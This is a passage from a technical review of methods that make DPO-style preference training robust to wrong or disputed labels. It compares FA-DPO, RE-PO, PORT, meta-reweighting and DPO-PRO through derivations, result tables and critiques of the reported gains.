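It then trains the policy with $w$ as a soft label and moves the annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of their labels. The coefficient for a soft label is $w-s$, and substituting for $w$ gives

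$$w-s=\frac{s(1-\varepsilon-m)}{m}=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,s(1-s)}{m}.$$

For the same flip rate, RE-PO and FA-DPO therefore make exactly the same update. The table compares it with DPO's.

| Model's probability for the recorded label | DPO | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

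DPO responds most strongly to labels that contradict a confident model, while these methods almost ignore them. Cao and colleagues write that when $w$ approaches zero, the update reverses and points towards the true preference, but for a single label that happens only if the estimated flip rate exceeds one half. Below that, the coefficient stays positive, so even a very suspicious label moves the policy slightly towards the labelled preference.

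To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues simulated labeling errors with a randomly generated rule based on the pairs' features. The table shows results with 40% of the training labels wrong. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs on which the policy gives the preferred response the higher implied reward. Win rates are measured against the model before preference training.

| Model and data | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
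|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

Reversing 40% of the labels lowered FA-DPO's accuracy in the first row by only about two points, from 73.1% with no flips. Random errors at that rate would destroy 96% of the information in a label on an evenly split pair. The simulated errors instead followed a rule that flipped every pair whose calculated flip probability exceeded 0.8, so anyone who learned the rule could reverse those labels and lose no information. Patterned errors can thus do more harm than random ones if training doesn't account for them, but less if training identifies the pattern.

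The test suits FA-DPO well because its flip predictor has the same form as the rule. The researchers made the task somewhat harder by giving the predictor only the length features. People's errors probably don't follow such a tidy rule, so gains should be smaller on real data.

The theory also doesn't show that training the policy and the flip predictor together makes both correct. One theorem shows that the policy learns the clean preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and another shows that the flip predictor converges if the policy's preferences are already correct.

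RE-PO's results are on data without added flips. On UltraFeedback prompts, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. These datasets don't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one person, which gives the whole dataset a single flip rate. The seven-point gain for Mistral depends on setting the initial reliability to 0.9. With initial values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99, RE-PO scored between 30.9% and 31.4%, about three points above DPO. Because these initial values were compared on the same benchmark as the headline result, three points seems a safer estimate of the gain than seven.

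### Weighting tokens and pairs

Zhu and colleagues reweight individual tokens because a wrong label doesn't make every word of the response misleading. A false answer may contain a correct intermediate step, for example. They define gradient bias as the average gradient with noisy labels minus the average with clean ones. For DPO with the true winner listed first, a flip changes the gradient by $\beta d$ whatever preference the model predicts, so the bias is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon d]$. This matches the formula from the two-group example when $p=1$, with the opposite sign because a gradient step moves against the gradient.

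Their method, PORT, comes from minimising an upper bound on this bias after weighting. The best weight for a token falls exponentially with the flip rate times the length of the token's gradient. Nobody knows the flip rate, and computing a gradient for every token is expensive, so PORT uses a substitute:

1. Rank the probabilities that the policy assigns to all tokens in a batch.
2. At each position, take the percentile rank $F_l$ of the recorded loser's token and subtract the rank $F_w$ of the recorded winner's token.
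3. Multiply that position's contribution to the margin by $1.5\,e^{-0.3(F_l-F_w)}$.

A position gets less weight if the policy assigns a higher probability to the loser's token than to the winner's. The substitute has a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it explains about a fifth of the variation. The proof also assumes that swapping the two responses leaves the weight unchanged, but the practical weight changes.

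When 30% of labels were flipped in AlpacaFarm, a simulated preference benchmark, PORT's win rate with Llama-2-7B was 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, a data-filtering method that came second. With Qwen3-4B, PORT and SamS were about level, at 53.6% and 53.8%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% lowered PORT's win rate from 68.5% to 65.9% and DPO's from 59.3% to 53.4%.

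Part of PORT's gain may come from giving every token more weight, rather than from treating individual tokens better. The difference in ranks lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. PORT therefore increases the contribution of every token, much as if $\beta$ were about one and a half times as large. Running DPO with a correspondingly larger $\beta$ would show how much of the gain comes from this scaling.

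Qu and colleagues weight whole pairs, and their metadata-free method learns the weights. If a recorded 1 has weight $g^+$ and a recorded 0 has weight $g^-$, DPO comes to rest at a margin of

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

Weighting recorded 1s and 0s in the right ratio cancels the effect of the flips. For a pair with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.66$, like those with concentrated errors in the email example, a recorded 1 would need 4.6 times the weight of a recorded 0.

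Finding this ratio normally requires some clean labels. Qu and colleagues prove that an ideal two-level procedure recovers the clean preferences. The inner level trains the policy on weighted noisy labels, and the outer level chooses the weights that make the policy best fit clean labels. In practice they replace the clean labels with a consistency test. They translate the prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the policy prefers the same response as it did with the original prompt. The test uses only pairs on which the policy is at least 60% confident. The proof doesn't cover this version, because a policy can be consistently wrong.

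The experiments used only random flips, so the results don't show how the method handles patterned errors. GPT-5.1 preferred the method's summaries to DPO's in about 61% of comparisons at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. In dialogue, the method's win rate was 65% at 20% flips, 74% at 30%, and 41% at 40%, where there were many ties. In dialogue with 40% flips, the method gave correct and flipped labels nearly equal average weights, 0.519 and 0.498. For summaries with 20% flips, the weights were 0.715 and 0.331.

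### Guarding against a range of probabilities

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, don't try to identify wrong labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label $\hat p$, treats it as uncertain, and trains against the least favourable probability in a range around it. A number $\rho$ sets the width of the range:

$$\hat p\pm\sqrt{\rho\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

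Training uses the lower end of the range if the policy favours the first response and the upper end if it favours the second. With $\hat p=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, the policy settles at $s=0.555$ instead of 0.7.

The two possible losses for a pair differ by $|u|$, so moving to the end of the range adds $\sqrt\rho\,\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,|u|$ to the average loss, as long as the range stays between 0 and 1. Since the loss has variance $\hat p(1-\hat p)u^2$, DPO-PRO minimises the average loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the loss's standard deviation. Label variance therefore directly penalises confident predictions. With a binary label the penalty is zero, so DPO-PRO needs several votes per pair or a judge that gives probabilities to differ from ordinary DPO.

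This penalty stops soft labels near 0.5 from moving the policy away from an even split. If $\hat p=0.6$ and $\rho=0.1$, the worst-case target is 0.445 when the policy favours the first response and 0.755 when it favours the second, so both targets push the policy back to an even split. The same happens for every soft label between 0.35 and 0.65 at this $\rho$.

Kim and colleagues used a reward model to produce soft labels for UltraFeedback and mixed each label with its reverse at a constant rate. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, scored by the same reward model. Dr.DPO is an earlier robust method that allows for changes to the whole dataset.

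| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper says that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level by this measure, but DPO and Dr.DPO both beat every version of it when 30% of the labels were flipped. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO and Dr.DPO also did better at 30%, and DPO-PRO led only at 60%.

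DPO-PRO does best at 60% because most of the labels favour the wrong response and it learns almost nothing from them. Mixing at that rate puts every soft label between 0.4 and 0.6, which is inside the range that DPO-PRO ignores at $\rho=0.1$. The reference policy then minimises the loss on every pair, so with exact training the model would never change.

On a second task, writing reward functions for a maternal health programme, DPO-PRO scored 63.9% and DPO 45.0% when 30% of the labels were flipped. With no labels flipped, DPO-PRO scored 35.3% and DPO 55.0%. Noise is unlikely to have nearly doubled DPO-PRO's success rate, so chance or some detail of the set-up probably affected these scores.

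### When the surprising label is right

FA-DPO, RE-PO and PORT all give less weight to labels that contradict the policy's current ranking of the responses. This reduces the influence of mistaken labels if the policy is right, but of correct labels if the policy is wrong or people really disagree.

If 30% of people sincerely prefer the longer summary and there are no recording errors, then $q=0.7$ and DPO settles at $s=0.7$. A method that assumes a flip rate of 0.1 settles at 0.75, and one that assumes 0.3 settles at 1. All three fit the labels equally well, even though the last treats the entire minority as mistakes.

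Early errors are a separate danger. Suppose everyone prefers the first response, a tenth of the labels are wrong, and the policy has reached $s=0.01$. If FA-DPO is given the correct flip rate, its average update still points in the right direction, but the update's coefficient is 0.065, compared with 0.89 for DPO. The policy recovers, but at first about 14 times more slowly than it would with DPO.

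It may never recover if training also estimates the flip rate. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ leaves $q$ unchanged:

$$(1-p)\,\varepsilon+p\,(1-\varepsilon)=q.$$

A policy that reverses every preference and treats most labels as wrong therefore fits the data as well as the correct policy does. Training can reach either solution, depending on where it starts. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers annotators' true reliabilities, but the proof assumes that the policy already has the correct preferences. If the policy's preferences were exactly reversed, RE-PO would estimate that an annotator who is 90% reliable is only 10% reliable.

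The RE-PO paper acknowledges that the method could trust incorrect labels if the starting model were badly misaligned. It responds that training starts from good instruction-tuned models, that the estimated reliabilities stayed stable, and that these estimates closely tracked the true values when synthetic errors were added. This is reasonable evidence that RE-PO can detect careless annotators. It is weaker evidence about systematic disagreement, because GPT-4o's labels served as the truth and the annotators differed only in how much artificial noise their labels contained.

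FA-DPO relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise noise, so Xu and colleagues train its flip predictor first. With 20% flips on HH_Golden, this warm-up raised the win rate from 53.2% to 82.9% in one of the training schedules they tried. But the argument works best for irregular errors. If the errors follow a simple feature such as length, they are also a general pattern, and the model may learn them as early as it learns the real preference. In the email example, the model learns the wrong lesson at the first step.

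In one meta-reweighting experiment, Qu and colleagues replaced the learned weight with $\sigma(u)$, the policy's probability for the recorded label, so labels the policy agreed with counted more. If gradients don't pass through the weight, the coefficient becomes $s(1-s)$, the same as for the symmetric loss, under which the policy learns only which response is more popular. On summaries, this fixed weight did about as well as the learned one with 30% flips (61.5% against 61.1%), but worse with 20% flips (55.0% against 61.6%) and 40% flips (49.4% against 61.1%). The gap doesn't grow steadily with the flip rate, and the errors were random flips, not minority opinions, so these results don't show what happens to correct labels to which the policy gives low probability.

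Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing what happens to correct labels. They split 128 pairs into two halves by how clearly the untrained policy separated the preferred response from the other, then trained on all of them. DPO reduced the loss in both halves at about the same rate, whereas PORT learned the less clearly separated half much more slowly. A separate reward model agreed with 59% of the labels in that half, so PORT probably slowed learning from some correct labels. Zhu and colleagues describe the slower learning as safely limiting the influence of noisy annotations, but they had sorted the pairs by the policy's uncertainty, not by whether the labels were wrong.

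RE-PO's experiment on MultiPref used real disagreement among 227 identified annotators. RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. It rated most annotators as reliable and gave less weight to a sizeable minority. Those annotators may have been careless, or they may have had different tastes. Zhang and colleagues had attributed most disagreement in their sample from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to differences in taste. The higher win rates can't settle which explanation is right, because they measure only how often an automated judge prefers the model's answers.
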